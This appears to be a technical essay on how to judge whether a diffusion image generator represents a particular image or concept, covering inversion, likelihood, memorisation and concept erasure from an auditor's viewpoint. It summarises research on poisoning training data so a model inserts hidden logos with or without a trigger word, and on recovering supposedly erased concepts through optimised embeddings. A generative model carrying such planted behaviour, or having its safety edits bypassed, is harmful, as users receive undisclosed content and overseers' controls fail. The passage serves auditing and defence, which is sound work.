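# What it means for an image generator to represent a particular image or concept

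## What is being asked when we ask whether a generator represents an image?

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. People who build these models, or go to court over them, say that a model "contains" or "knows" a certain image, or a concept such as a painter's style. These words cover several different claims about what the model does, and evidence for one claim may not settle the others.

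Suppose an auditor is checking a text-to-image model for behaviour its makers have not disclosed. The auditor has a photograph of a backpack with an unfamiliar logo and suspects that somebody has trained the model to draw that logo. The auditor inverts the photograph, which means running the generator backwards or using optimisation to find an input that reproduces it. The model then reproduces the photograph almost perfectly from that input, including the logo. The auditor must now decide what this result shows about the model.

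"Almost perfectly" is a fair description of how well current tools reconstruct images. Kim, Yoon and Hong (2026), in *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness*, inverted existing pictures into Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev. Their reconstructions averaged 28.29 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score of pixel error on which higher is better, compared with 19.54 for the simplest kind of inversion. Those scores correspond to typical errors of about 0.04 and 0.11 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

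The model might reproduce the photograph because the photograph was in its training data, or because the model can reproduce almost any photograph from a suitable input, in which case the logo makes no difference. Neither explanation shows whether the model would ever put that logo on a backpack for an ordinary user.

### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that most open image generators follow. In this design, an encoder network $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the image latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder network $\mathcal{D}$ turns the image latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model used in much of the research, the image latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, while the 512 × 512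 picture has 786,432 colour values.

Compression loses some detail, which limits how accurate any reconstruction can be. *FlowOpt* (Ronai, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2025) measured this limit by passing photographs through the encoder and decoder without running the generator. A small mismatch between the auditor's photograph and its reconstruction may therefore come from the decoder and not reflect what the generator can do.

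The generator proper works on latents. During training, a fixed rule mixes each image latent with noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, which runs from 0 (clean) to $T$ (almost pure noise). The noise $\epsilon$ is an array of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with the same shape as $z_0$. The designers fix a schedule in advance for $\bar\alpha_t$, which falls from 1 at $t=0$ to nearly 0 at $t=T$. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for example, the image latent has weight 0.5 in the mixture and the noise has weight 0.87.

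A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, where $\theta$ are its trained weights, receives the mixture and predicts the noise in it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared error of this prediction. The third input, $c$, is the prompt embedding, a list of vectors that a text encoder produces from the prompt. Cross-attention layers inside the network use these vectors when processing each region of the picture.

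To generate, the program draws a seed latent $z_T$ at random from the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and works down from $T$ to 0. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave the version of this procedure, known as DDIM, that matters most for inversion. Write $u_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for the weight of the image latent in the mixture and $v_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ for the weight of the noise. Each step first estimates the clean latent by subtracting the guessed noise,

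$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - v_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{u_t},$$

and then mixes the same guessed noise back in at the next lower level:

$$z_{t-1} = u_{t-1}\,\hat z_0 + v_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

Older samplers add fresh random noise at every step. The deterministic form of DDIM adds none, so for a given model and settings, the seed latent $z_T$ and the prompt $c$ determine the picture. We can then write the whole generator, including the decoder, as a function $G(z_T, c)$, and it makes sense to look for the input that produces a given picture.

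In practice the sampler also exaggerates the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had one network make two noise guesses at each step, one with the condition and one without, and extrapolated from the second through the first. In *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) the rule has its now common form,

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big],$$

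where $\varnothing$ is the embedding of an empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the rule gives back the ordinary prompted guess. Larger values buy better-looking samples at the cost of variety, as Ho and Salimans showed. For an auditor this means that a single set of weights gives different distributions of pictures at different scales, and a statement such as "the model rarely draws this" needs a value of $s$ attached.

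### Running it backwards

Solving the DDIM step for $z_t$ gives an exact rule for climbing from a cleaner latent to a noisier one. The catch is that the rule requires $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, the noise guess at the very latent it is supposed to find. Standard inversion, which Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, lay out in full, breaks the circle by reusing the guess from the latent it already has. With the weights $u_t$ and $v_t$ as before, the formula is

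$$z_t \approx \frac{u_t}{u_{t-1}}\, z_{t-1} + \left(v_t - \frac{u_t}{u_{t-1}}\, v_{t-1}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,c).$$

The auditor starts from the photograph's image latent $z_0$ and applies this formula $T$ times to estimate the seed latent. Each substitution introduces a small error, and the errors accumulate. Guidance makes them worse, so the editing method in *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) inverts at a guidance scale of 1. Because it samples at 7.5, it has to optimise an extra embedding to compensate for the mismatch.

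More careful methods use the exact rule. Fixed-point inversion tries a value for $z_t$, computes what the rule would return, and repeats until the two agree. Kim and colleagues ran this from 16 random starting points on the same picture. The runs ended far apart, each close to satisfying the equation, so one picture can have several usable seeds. Ronai and colleagues don't invert the individual steps. They treat the whole process from seed to image latent as a black box and adjust the seed until the output matches the target.

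All of these fit the general definition in the survey *Image Inversion* (2025), which is to find the latent whose output is as close as possible to the given image. For practically any picture and any generator, even a very poor one, some latent comes closest, so whether the inversion has worked depends on a threshold that somebody chooses. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, count 25 decibels or more as a high-quality reconstruction, which allows a typical pixel error of about 0.06.

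The newest open models use different equations but have the same problem with inversion. FLUX.1, which *oboro* (2025) describes as a 12-billion-parameter network with two text encoders and a 16-channel image latent, is a rectified flow. Training mixes the image latent $z_0$ and noise $z_1$ along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction of that line, $z_1 - z_0$, instead of the noise. Generation still starts from Gaussian noise and proceeds in small deterministic steps, and inverting those steps still requires the network's output at a point that is not yet known.

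### One picture or a kind of picture

The auditor's suspicion is about a logo. The evidence is about one photograph.

A particular image is a single point in the space of possible images. A concept is a large set of images, such as all pictures containing a given logo, all pictures of churches, or all pictures in the style of Van Gogh. Nobody can list every image in such a set, so researchers define it by a judge, a function $h$ that returns 1 if a picture shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The concept is then $C = \{x : h(x) = 1\}$. The judge may be a person or a classifier. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used one network to find logo-like regions in a picture and another to compare each region with a reference logo, and counted the logo as present if the similarity was above 0.5.

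A judge deciding whether an image shows a concept makes mistakes, and these affect the result. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which an automatic classifier recognised the intended concept in 78.0% of images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. The remaining 22% include both images the model got wrong and images the classifier got wrong.

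Rusanovsky and colleagues distinguish between forgetting an image and forgetting a concept. They say a model has forgotten an image when it can no longer generate that specific picture with reasonable likelihood, and has forgotten a concept when it can no longer generate *any* picture of that kind with reasonable likelihood. They define memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether or not it was in the training data. Whether a model can generate a picture is a separate question from whether it was trained on it, and a copyright lawyer and a safety auditor may need answers to different questions.

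A model can fail a test for a particular image even if it would pass a test for the concept. Stable Diffusion draws churches on request, but it may smear the brickwork when it reconstructs a photograph of one church. Rusanovsky and colleagues got lower reconstruction scores for churches and Van Gogh paintings than for parachutes, and they attribute the gap to fine texture. We can learn little from a low reconstruction score about whether the model can draw a church.

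A generator may also return a particular image without representing the concept it shows. The returned backpack photograph is only one of the possible pictures with that logo, and its seed latent may be of no use for producing the others. Jang and colleagues worked with 14 logos that the standard version of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, could not generate. Inversion could still return a photograph containing one of those logos, because drawing a logo on request is a different task from reproducing a supplied arrangement of pixels. To learn about the concept, the auditor would have to see the logo appear on a mug or a shop front that no input had specified.

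Single images and concepts also require different measures of probability. A generator with continuous random seeds has essentially no chance of producing one exact image latent, so for a single image we can only use the density, which is the height of the probability function at that point. A concept covers a whole region of latents, so integrating the density over that region can give it an ordinary probability, such as 3% of outputs.

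### Five criteria

People who say that a model represents something usually have one of five tests in mind. Below, $x$ is an image, $C$ is a concept, and $p$ is the probability density of the model's outputs at stated settings.

- Density: the model represents $x$ if $p(x)$, or $p(x \mid c)$ for a given prompt, is high compared with its value at other images of a similar sort.
- Reachability: the model represents $x$ if there is a seed latent $z_T$ in the typical set, and a prompt $c$, for which the distance between $G(z_T,c)$ and $x$ falls below a stated threshold.
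- Editability: the model represents $x$ if, starting from an input that reproduces $x$, a small change to the seed or a change of prompt from $c$ to $c'$ yields a realistic picture in which the intended part has changed and the rest has stayed.
- Decomposition: the model represents $x$ or $C$ if some combination of concepts that a prompt can name, for instance a weighted sum of their embeddings $\sum_i a_i\, e(k_i)$, makes the model produce $x$ or a member of $C$.
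- Unprompted generation: the model represents $C$ if $\Pr[\,G(z_T,c)\in C\,]$, with $z_T$ drawn at random and $c$ drawn from a stated set of ordinary prompts that do not ask for $C$, is higher than for a control model that lacks $C$.

In a latent diffusion model, the density is over image latents, because the decoder's outputs occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all pixel arrays. The definition of reachability requires a seed to lie in the typical set, the region where nearly all random seeds fall. For a seed with 16,384 entries, that region is a shell about 128 from the origin, although the seed density is highest at the origin. The definition includes this requirement because inversion can return seeds that random sampling would not. *There and Back Again* (2024) reports that latents from DDIM inversion contain traces of the original picture that freshly sampled noise lacks.

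The criteria also involve different kinds of claim. Reachability and decomposition are claims that something exists, so one suitable input is enough, however long it took to find. Unprompted generation is a claim about frequency, which a single picture cannot establish. Density is a number assigned to a point, without any search or sample. Editability concerns the neighbourhood of an input already found. The auditor's result bears most directly on reachability, but even for that criterion it is incomplete until somebody checks the seed.

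### What an auditor may be looking for

A hidden behaviour is something the model is disposed to do that its ordinary description and testing do not reveal. The unfamiliar logo could be a sign of any of four hidden behaviours.

The first possibility is that somebody has altered the training data or the weights so that a certain word or pattern in the input triggers a planted response. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues altered a quarter of the training images to tie a logo to the word "backpack", and the logo then appeared in 78.5% of test outputs. A tester whose prompts never mention backpacks could miss this behaviour.

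An untriggered insertion needs no trigger word. Jang and colleagues added logos to training images without changing the captions, then fine-tuned SDXL on the result. When every training image contained the logo, it appeared in 45.00% of outputs for new prompts on one dataset and 39.68% on another, averaged over eight invented logos. The first model would have passed ordinary quality testing, since its score for matching pictures to prompts was 0.313, against 0.314 for a model they fine-tuned on the unaltered images. The model fine-tuned on unaltered images is the kind of control that the unprompted-generation criterion requires.

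The photograph may also be a memorised image, a training picture that the model reproduces almost exactly from an input that does not itself specify the picture. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) credits Carlini and colleagues with showing in 2023 that diffusion models can emit individual training images. The condition on the input matters here because the auditor derived the seed from the photograph, so the seed may itself specify the picture.

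Finally, the logo may be a suppressed concept, one the model could once draw but now appears unable to draw. The usual cause is concept erasure, which edits a trained model's weights so that it stops drawing a chosen concept. Developers use it to block sexual imagery, likenesses of private individuals and the styles of living artists, because retraining from scratch on cleaned data costs too much. Some methods retrain parts of the network so that the forbidden prompt produces a neutral picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) directly calculates a change to the cross-attention weights, where the text enters the network. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training updates on examples of the concept to make the model less likely to generate them.

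Lu and colleagues distinguish two possible effects of such an edit. It might steer the model away from the concept when the prompt names it but leave the model able to draw it, or it might destroy that ability. Ordinary prompts hardly separate the two. Averaged over ten kinds of object and three art styles, the classifier found the erased concept in 4.4% of images after UCE and 0.6% after gradient ascent. When Lu and colleagues optimised a new text embedding to bring the concept back, the rate rose to 71.2% for UCE but stayed at 0.6% for gradient ascent. The apparently thorough method did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2% of images after gradient ascent, against 75.0% after UCE.

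## Does a high probability density mean the model would produce the image?

A high probability density for the backpack photograph does not show that the model would draw such a picture. An auditor who uses the density criterion to infer this can be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude. A diffusion model assigns its highest densities to blank, blurred and cartoon-like pictures that ordinary sampling does not return. Density is informative when the auditor compares it for one photograph under two prompts, or studies how steeply it falls around a suspected memorised image.

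### How a diffusion model assigns a density

As the steps of the deterministic sampler shrink, the path from noise to picture approaches a smooth curve. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, set out the equation of that curve, the probability-flow equation:

$$\frac{dz_t}{dt} = F(z_t,t) = f(t)\,z_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\, s_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ come from the noise schedule. The score $s_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density, which points in the direction in which a noisy latent's density rises fastest. It is the model's noise guess, rescaled as $s_\theta = -\epsilon_\theta / v_t$.

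Now follow the curve upwards, from picture to noise, together with the curves of neighbouring latents. Where the curves spread apart the density thins out, and where they crowd together it rises. The divergence of $F$ measures the spreading at each point. At the top of the climb the distribution is a standard normal, whose density everybody knows, so adding up the spreading along the way gives the density of the picture:

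$$\log p(z_0) = \log \mathcal{N}(z_T; 0, I) + \int_0^T \operatorname{div} F(z_t,t)\,dt.$$

The first term is the likelihood of the inverted seed, which by itself is not the density of the picture. The second term takes more computation because, for a Stable Diffusion latent, the divergence is a sum of 16,384 derivatives. Programs estimate this sum with random vectors, which according to Karczewski and colleagues takes roughly twice as much computation as the score.

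A cheaper calculation gives a lower limit on the log-density, the variational bound:

$$\log p(z_0 \mid c) \;\ge\; C - \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^T w(t)\; \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \big\|^2 dt.$$

Here $w(t)$ is the rate at which the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio falls, and $C$ hardly depends on the picture. Computing the bound involves adding noise to the picture, using the network to predict that noise, recording the squared error, and averaging over many noise levels and draws. A picture scores well if the network can easily separate it from the noise. This is easier for a blank wall than for a bed of gravel, which suggests that plain pictures will score highest.

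Different estimates of probability density agree closely, so measurement error does not explain the problems with using density as a criterion. Karczewski and colleagues devised an estimate that accumulates during ordinary random sampling and needs no extra computation. They compared it with the probability-flow value on 512 samples from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The correlations were 0.996 and 0.999.

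Both formulas, as written, describe the model at a guidance scale of 1. The usual justification for guidance at scale $s$ is that it samples from a distribution proportional to $p(x\mid c)^s\,p(x)^{1-s}$, which would let an auditor convert unguided densities into guided ones. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two-dimensional data for which the target distribution could be written down. At a scale of 4, the guided samples visibly did not match that distribution.

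### Density at a point, probability of a set

Seed latents make a clean example, because their distribution is exactly known. For a Stable Diffusion seed, with $d = 16{,}384$ entries, the negative log-density in nats (units of the natural logarithm) is

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 .$$

The all-zero latent has norm 0 and a negative log-density of about 15,056 nats. A typical random seed has norm $\sqrt{d} = 128$, which adds 8,192 nats, for a total of about 23,248. The density at zero is therefore higher than the density at a typical seed by a factor of $e^{8192}$, or about $10^{3{,}558}$.

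Nobody will ever draw the all-zero latent or anything near it. The chance that a random seed has a norm below 120 is less than one in $10^{28}$. This is because the amount of space at distance $r$ from the origin grows as $r^{16{,}383}$, while the density shrinks as $e^{-r^2/2}$. Their product peaks very close to $r = 128$, so the typical set lies there. A large enough region can hold nearly all of the probability even though every point in it has a low density.

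One could object that nobody proposes to rank blank latents against real ones, and that among realistic pictures the denser should still be the likelier. A second example disposes of that. Suppose a model draws from a broad Gaussian with spread 1 almost always, and once in a million draws from a second Gaussian, centred far away, with a spread of 0.99. The second component stands for some rare planted picture and its small variations. Its peak density relative to that of the broad component is

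$$10^{-6} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.99}\right)^{16{,}384} \approx 3 \times 10^{65}.$$

A 1% difference in spread, compounded over 16,384 dimensions, far outweighs the factor of a million. The same ratio holds between typical draws from the two components, so considering only typical pictures does not help. An auditor who ranked this model's outputs by density would put the one-in-a-million picture first, with a density 65 orders of magnitude higher than the others.

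Density also depends on how images are encoded as numbers, whereas the probability of a set of images does not. Doubling every number in the latent lowers every image's log-density by 11,357 nats without changing any image's chance of being generated. The ranking of images by density stays the same in this case, but a different encoder may stretch some regions of the space more than others, which can reverse the order of two images.

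### What the densest pictures look like

Karczewski and colleagues went looking for the peaks. Their high-density sampler begins like any other: draw a seed and remove noise down to a chosen level $t$. From there to zero it follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f(t)\,y - g(t)^2\, s_\theta(y,t),$$

which differs from the probability-flow equation only in the missing factor of one half. An ordinary random sampler also uses the full score but adds fresh noise at each step, and the noise pushes the latent back out to where the volume is. The high-density sampler leaves the noise out. If the data were Gaussian it would land, almost exactly, on the densest picture compatible with the noisy latent at level $t$. In the example of the seeds, starting it from pure noise would lead to the all-zero latent.

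The method is only approximate for photographs, because their distribution is not Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, it still found images with a higher probability density than all 512 ordinary samples drawn from the same noisy starting point, at every noise level tested. On larger models of faces, churches and ImageNet objects, the kind of image depended on the noise level at which the method switched. Switching at high noise produced blank images, and switching at low noise produced blurred photographs. Switching at moderate noise produced images resembling cartoon drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues report a similar pattern in latent diffusion models.

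They then blurred photographs from FFHQ-256, a set of 256-pixel portraits. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, as measured by the size of its compressed PNG file. Images with smaller files had higher likelihood. The correlation is this high partly because the file sizes varied so widely. The images were 192 portraits, each in one unblurred and six blurred versions, some of them blurred almost to nothing. The correlation may well be weaker among unblurred portraits. The finding that blur raises likelihood does not depend on the range of file sizes, because it comes from comparing each portrait with blurred versions of itself.

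If probability density measures how well a model represents an image, a face generator represents a cartoon face better than any of the faces it generates. Density could still serve as a definition of representation, but it is useless for predicting what the model will generate.

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) had run into this problem earlier, in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*. They wanted to find unusual images and first tried the diffusion model's own likelihood estimates, but these disagreed with human judgment and with several common measures of how unusual an image is. So they instead fitted a Gaussian to the internal features of an image classifier. Karczewski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which generative models gave higher likelihoods to images from outside their training data than to the training data, and in which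 pasting a grey patch into an image raised its likelihood.

### How much real photographs differ

Log-density hardly varies among randomly drawn seeds, with a standard deviation of about 91 nats around 23,248. The densities of photographs behave quite differently, so an auditor can't rely on an odd density to flag a picture.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) built a network that outputs the log-density of an image in one pass. They trained it both to remove noise and to predict how the density changes with the noise level. The second task links the densities at all noise levels, so the nearly Gaussian density at the noisiest level sets the scale for the rest. They then scored the 50,000 ImageNet test images, reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels. The log-densities spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, so over 4,096 pixels the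 highest density was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest.

Both photographs were in the same test set of 50,000. Guth and colleagues explain this by noting that the frequency of a given density level is the density multiplied by the volume of images at that level, and the two almost cancel. A busy picture has a far lower density than a plain one, but there are far more busy pictures. An auditor who knows the density but not the volume can therefore infer almost nothing about frequency.

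They found that the highest-density images showed small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, while the lowest-density images were filled with closely packed texture. Brightness had little effect on density, but raising an image's contrast lowered it. From these findings, we should expect a photo of the auditor's backpack to score high against a white studio backdrop and low on gravel, even with the same logo in both shots.

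The density estimates seem sound as far as anyone can check. Two networks trained on separate halves of the data gave nearly the same density to each image once each had been trained on 100,000 images, so the values do not depend on the particular images in one training set. Both networks could still share a bias, and detecting it would require a known true density.

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) mostly confirms these findings. It extended the method and used it to score different ways of filling in a missing part of an image. Smoother completions had higher densities than more detailed ones. One completion method behaves like a search for the most probable answer, and its completions had higher densities than those from the new sampler. The new sampler's completions had densities close to that of the original photograph.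 Aiming for high density made the completions less faithful to the original scene.

In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) applied the same density model to whole collections of artificial images. They measured how much the spread of densities in each collection differed from that in real photographs, then trained vision networks on nine of the collections. Networks trained on collections with a greater mismatch tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.87). Three of the nine collections were fractal or noise patterns, which strongly influence the trend, so I would not rely on the exact figure. They classed the pictures that a diffusion model made at high guidance as over-concentrated because, although each may look plausible, together they occupy too narrow a range of densities.

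One follow-up seems to show the opposite. Yu, OuYang and colleagues (*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, 2026) trained a density model that fits held-out ImageNet images better than Guth and colleagues' model, at 2.94 bits per dimension against 3.36. They report that it gives high probability to sharper images and lower probability to blurrier ones, which they call consistent with the earlier result.

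Yu and colleagues judged the test images at either end of their ranking by eye. A small dark object on a white page has crisp outlines and almost no texture, so it is both "sharper" and simpler than a photograph full of repeating pattern. If such images fill the top of their ranking, both groups are describing the same pictures in different words. But the broader claim that blur lowers density conflicts with the experiment of Karczewski and colleagues, who blurred a single portrait and found that its likelihood rose. Comparing different photographs cannot isolate the effect of blur, so the controlled experiment deserves more weight, although it used a different model and only faces. Blurring the ImageNet images and scoring them again with the new model would settle the matter. The new model's better average fit does not, because an average over the test set does not show whether individual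 images are in the right order.

### One photograph, two prompts

Much of what makes raw density misleading disappears when the auditor subtracts one log-density from another for the same picture. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c).$$

The left side measures how much the picture's probability density increases when the prompt names a concept. A white background raises both terms on the left, so its effect largely cancels, as does the effect of the choice of units. The remainder measures how strongly the model associates the picture with the concept.

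Falkiewicz and colleagues found evidence that the cancellation works in practice. They computed the log-density of every ImageNet training image with and without its class label, and ranked the images within each class by $\omega \log p(x\mid y) + (1-\omega)\log p(x)$, where $y$ is the label. At $\omega = 1$ this is the conditional log-density, and larger values give more weight to the difference between the two log-densities. They then compared the top and bottom tenth of each ranking using CLIP, a separate network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. At $\omega = 1$ the top-ranked images were on average much simpler than the bottom-ranked ones. As $\omega$ grew, that gap nearly disappeared, though individual classes varied a good deal. In the hammerhead shark class, a picture of what looks like a great white shark with digitally added sabre teeth dropped to the bottom at $\omega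 = 32$, but not at lower values.

A diffusion classifier uses the same comparison to recognise what is in a picture. It adds noise to the picture and has the model predict that noise once for each candidate prompt, such as "a photo of a church" and "a photo of a parachute". After repeating this at many noise levels, it picks the prompt with the smallest weighted average error, which amounts to picking the prompt that gives the picture the highest estimated density. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) did this using Stable Diffusion without further training. The classifier trailed networks built for recognition, but did better than them on tasks that depend on how the parts of a scene and its description fit together.

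Success at classification is evidence that the model has information about a concept. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) reports that earlier diffusion classifiers reached 61.40% accuracy on ImageNet and took about 1,000 seconds per image. Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The paper's faster method reached 71.44% in 0.03 seconds per image, but it also uses DINOv2, a separate vision network, so its score doesn't measure only what the generator has learned.

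The score also depends on how the noise levels are weighted. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) describes choosing these weights by hand to resemble weights learned on one labelled dataset. The resulting score is tuned and only approximates a likelihood.

Errors are a more serious worry, because the auditor is subtracting two large numbers that are nearly equal. If a log-density is around 23,000 nats, an error of 0.1% in one of the two terms changes the ratio by a factor of about ten billion. Only errors common to both terms cancel. Falkiewicz and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the ratio to reweight images for training. At $\omega = 32$, an error of half a nat multiplies an image's weight by about five million, so they had to cap the largest weights.

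The comparison needs a prompt that names the concept, but the auditor does not know what word, if any, refers to the unfamiliar logo. The auditor could instead score the photograph under the suspect model and under a control model that was not trained on images of the logo, using the same prompt for both. The effect of the image's simplicity should again largely cancel, provided that the two models differ in little else. A positive result would mean that the suspect model denoises this picture more accurately than the control model does. It would not show how often the suspect model draws the logo for ordinary users, because a ratio of two densities at one point is not a frequency.

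### Sharp peaks around memorised images

If the model has memorised the photograph, its probability density has a narrow peak at that image. The shape of the peak may reveal the memorisation even though the height could not.

Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, describe the shape by counting dimensions. The local intrinsic dimension at a picture is the number of independent directions in which one can change it slightly and stay among the pictures the model produces. If the dimension is zero, the model can only repeat the picture exactly. If it is low but positive, the model copies the picture partially, so the colours may vary while the layout stays fixed. Ross and colleagues show partial copies from Stable Diffusion 1.5 that differ so much from the training image that a search for near-identical pixels would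 miss them.

Comparing the model's dimension at a picture, $\mathrm{LID}_\theta(x)$, with that of the true data distribution, $\mathrm{LID}_*(x)$, separates two causes of memorisation. If the model's dimension is lower, the model has overfitted. If both are low, the model has correctly learned data that varies little around that picture. Duplicates cause this second kind of memorisation, because a photograph that recurs exactly in the data has dimension zero even for a perfect model. A specific prompt can also cause it, since adding a condition never raises the dimension, and few pictures match the title "The Great Wave off Kanagawa". Comparing likelihoods on training and test images cannot detect this second kind.

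Researchers disagree about whether it counts as memorisation. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) does not class naturally low variation as undesirable memorisation, but it does not consider duplication a natural property of the data. An auditor who finds a duplicated product photograph would therefore reach different verdicts under the two papers, even with the same measurement.

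There is also no sharp line between a model that has memorised its training data and one that has not. *Losing dimensions* (2024) reports that the estimated dimension fell smoothly as diffusion models were trained on smaller and smaller datasets. At intermediate dataset sizes the generated pictures looked foggy and washed out, and they became clear again when the model was reproducing training examples.

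Sharpness is a closely related measure. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) measures it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density. The Hessian's eigenvalues show how fast the log-density curves in each direction. For a Gaussian of spread $\sigma$, every eigenvalue is $-1/\sigma^2$, so a large negative value means a narrow peak. Jeon, Kim and No first trained a model on handwritten digits, using a single "9" repeated many times and a normal variety of "3"s. The repeated 9 had large negative eigenvalues, while the 3s did not. They then tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30 prompts that led to exact copies of training images, 30 that led to partial copies and 30 that led to new pictures. The stronger the memorisation, the fewer eigenvalues were zero or above. This difference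 was present at the first sampling step, before any picture had formed.

Computing every eigenvalue of a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix is out of the question in routine use. Jeon and colleagues use a shortcut that is exact for Gaussians, where the average squared length of the score equals minus the sum of the eigenvalues:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s(x)\|^2 = -\operatorname{tr} H .$$

They found that it also held well in Stable Diffusion. The same reasoning explains an older detection method, which measures the length of the difference between the prompted and unprompted scores. This difference is in effect the direction in which guidance pushes.

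Sharpness and height are different quantities, as the earlier spike shows. Its peak was $10^{65}$ times higher than the broad component's, yet its eigenvalues are −1.02, compared with −1 for the broad component, so a sharpness test would barely distinguish the two. A spike with a spread of 0.01 would have eigenvalues of −10,000 and be easy to detect. The one-in-a-million weight doesn't affect the eigenvalues in either case, because taking the logarithm turns the weight into an added constant and differentiating removes it. A sharp peak is evidence that the model has stored something close to the picture, but it doesn't indicate how often sampling ends up there.

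That gap hardly mattered in the Stable Diffusion experiment, because Jeon and colleagues began with prompts already known to produce the copies. An auditor who has only the photograph has no such prompt, and extracting a training image without one is a different task. Plain pictures can also cause false alarms. Guth and colleagues found that high-density images, which are sparse and have blank backgrounds, have low-dimensional neighbourhoods. A dimension test may therefore flag a picture of a backpack on a white backdrop as memorised merely because it is simple, so the auditor would need to run the same test, for comparison, on equally plain photographs that cannot have been in the training data.

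## If a latent reproduces the image, does the model represent it?

Even a network that has learned nothing can return a photograph when given the right seed latent, so finding such a latent does not show that a model represents the photograph. The auditor's reconstruction of the backpack is evidence about the logo only if random sampling could plausibly have drawn the seed and a comparable model trained without the logo fails to reconstruct the photograph. Researchers have done a good deal of work on the first condition and very little on the second.

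### A network that always outputs zero

Take the DDIM formulas and replace the trained network with one whose output is zero for every latent, noise level and prompt. What follows is a derivation from those formulas, not an experimental result. With $\epsilon_\theta = 0$, the sampling step shrinks to

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{u_{t-1}}{u_t}\, z_t .$$

Each step only rescales the latent. Over all $T$ steps the intermediate factors cancel, and since $u_0 = 1$ the finished latent is $z_0 = z_T / u_T$. Solving for the seed gives

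$$z_T = u_T\, z_0 = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; z_0 .$$

Every image latent therefore has a seed, a lower-contrast copy of itself, from which sampling recovers the latent exactly. Standard inversion reuses an earlier noise prediction at each step, but this adds no error here because the earlier and new predictions are both zero. If an auditor inverted the backpack photograph with this network and then sampled from the resulting seed, any error in the reconstruction would come only from the encoder and decoder.

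The seed's one visible defect is its small norm. In Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, $\bar\alpha_T$ is about 0.0047, so $u_T$ is about 0.07. If the image latent has a norm of 128, the seed's norm is about 9, whereas random seeds have norms close to 128. Checking the seed's density wouldn't reveal this defect, because its density is far higher than any ordinary seed's, so detecting it requires checking whether the seed lies in the typical set.

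The zero network multiplies an ordinary random seed by about 15, so the decoder receives static. The network can produce every image from some seed, but ordinary sampling would never produce a recognisable one.

### Why every image has a seed

Trained networks have nearly the same property. In the limit of very small steps, the curves from noise to picture never meet, so each finished latent lies on exactly one curve and traces back to exactly one seed. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore treat deterministic inversion as lossless in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*.

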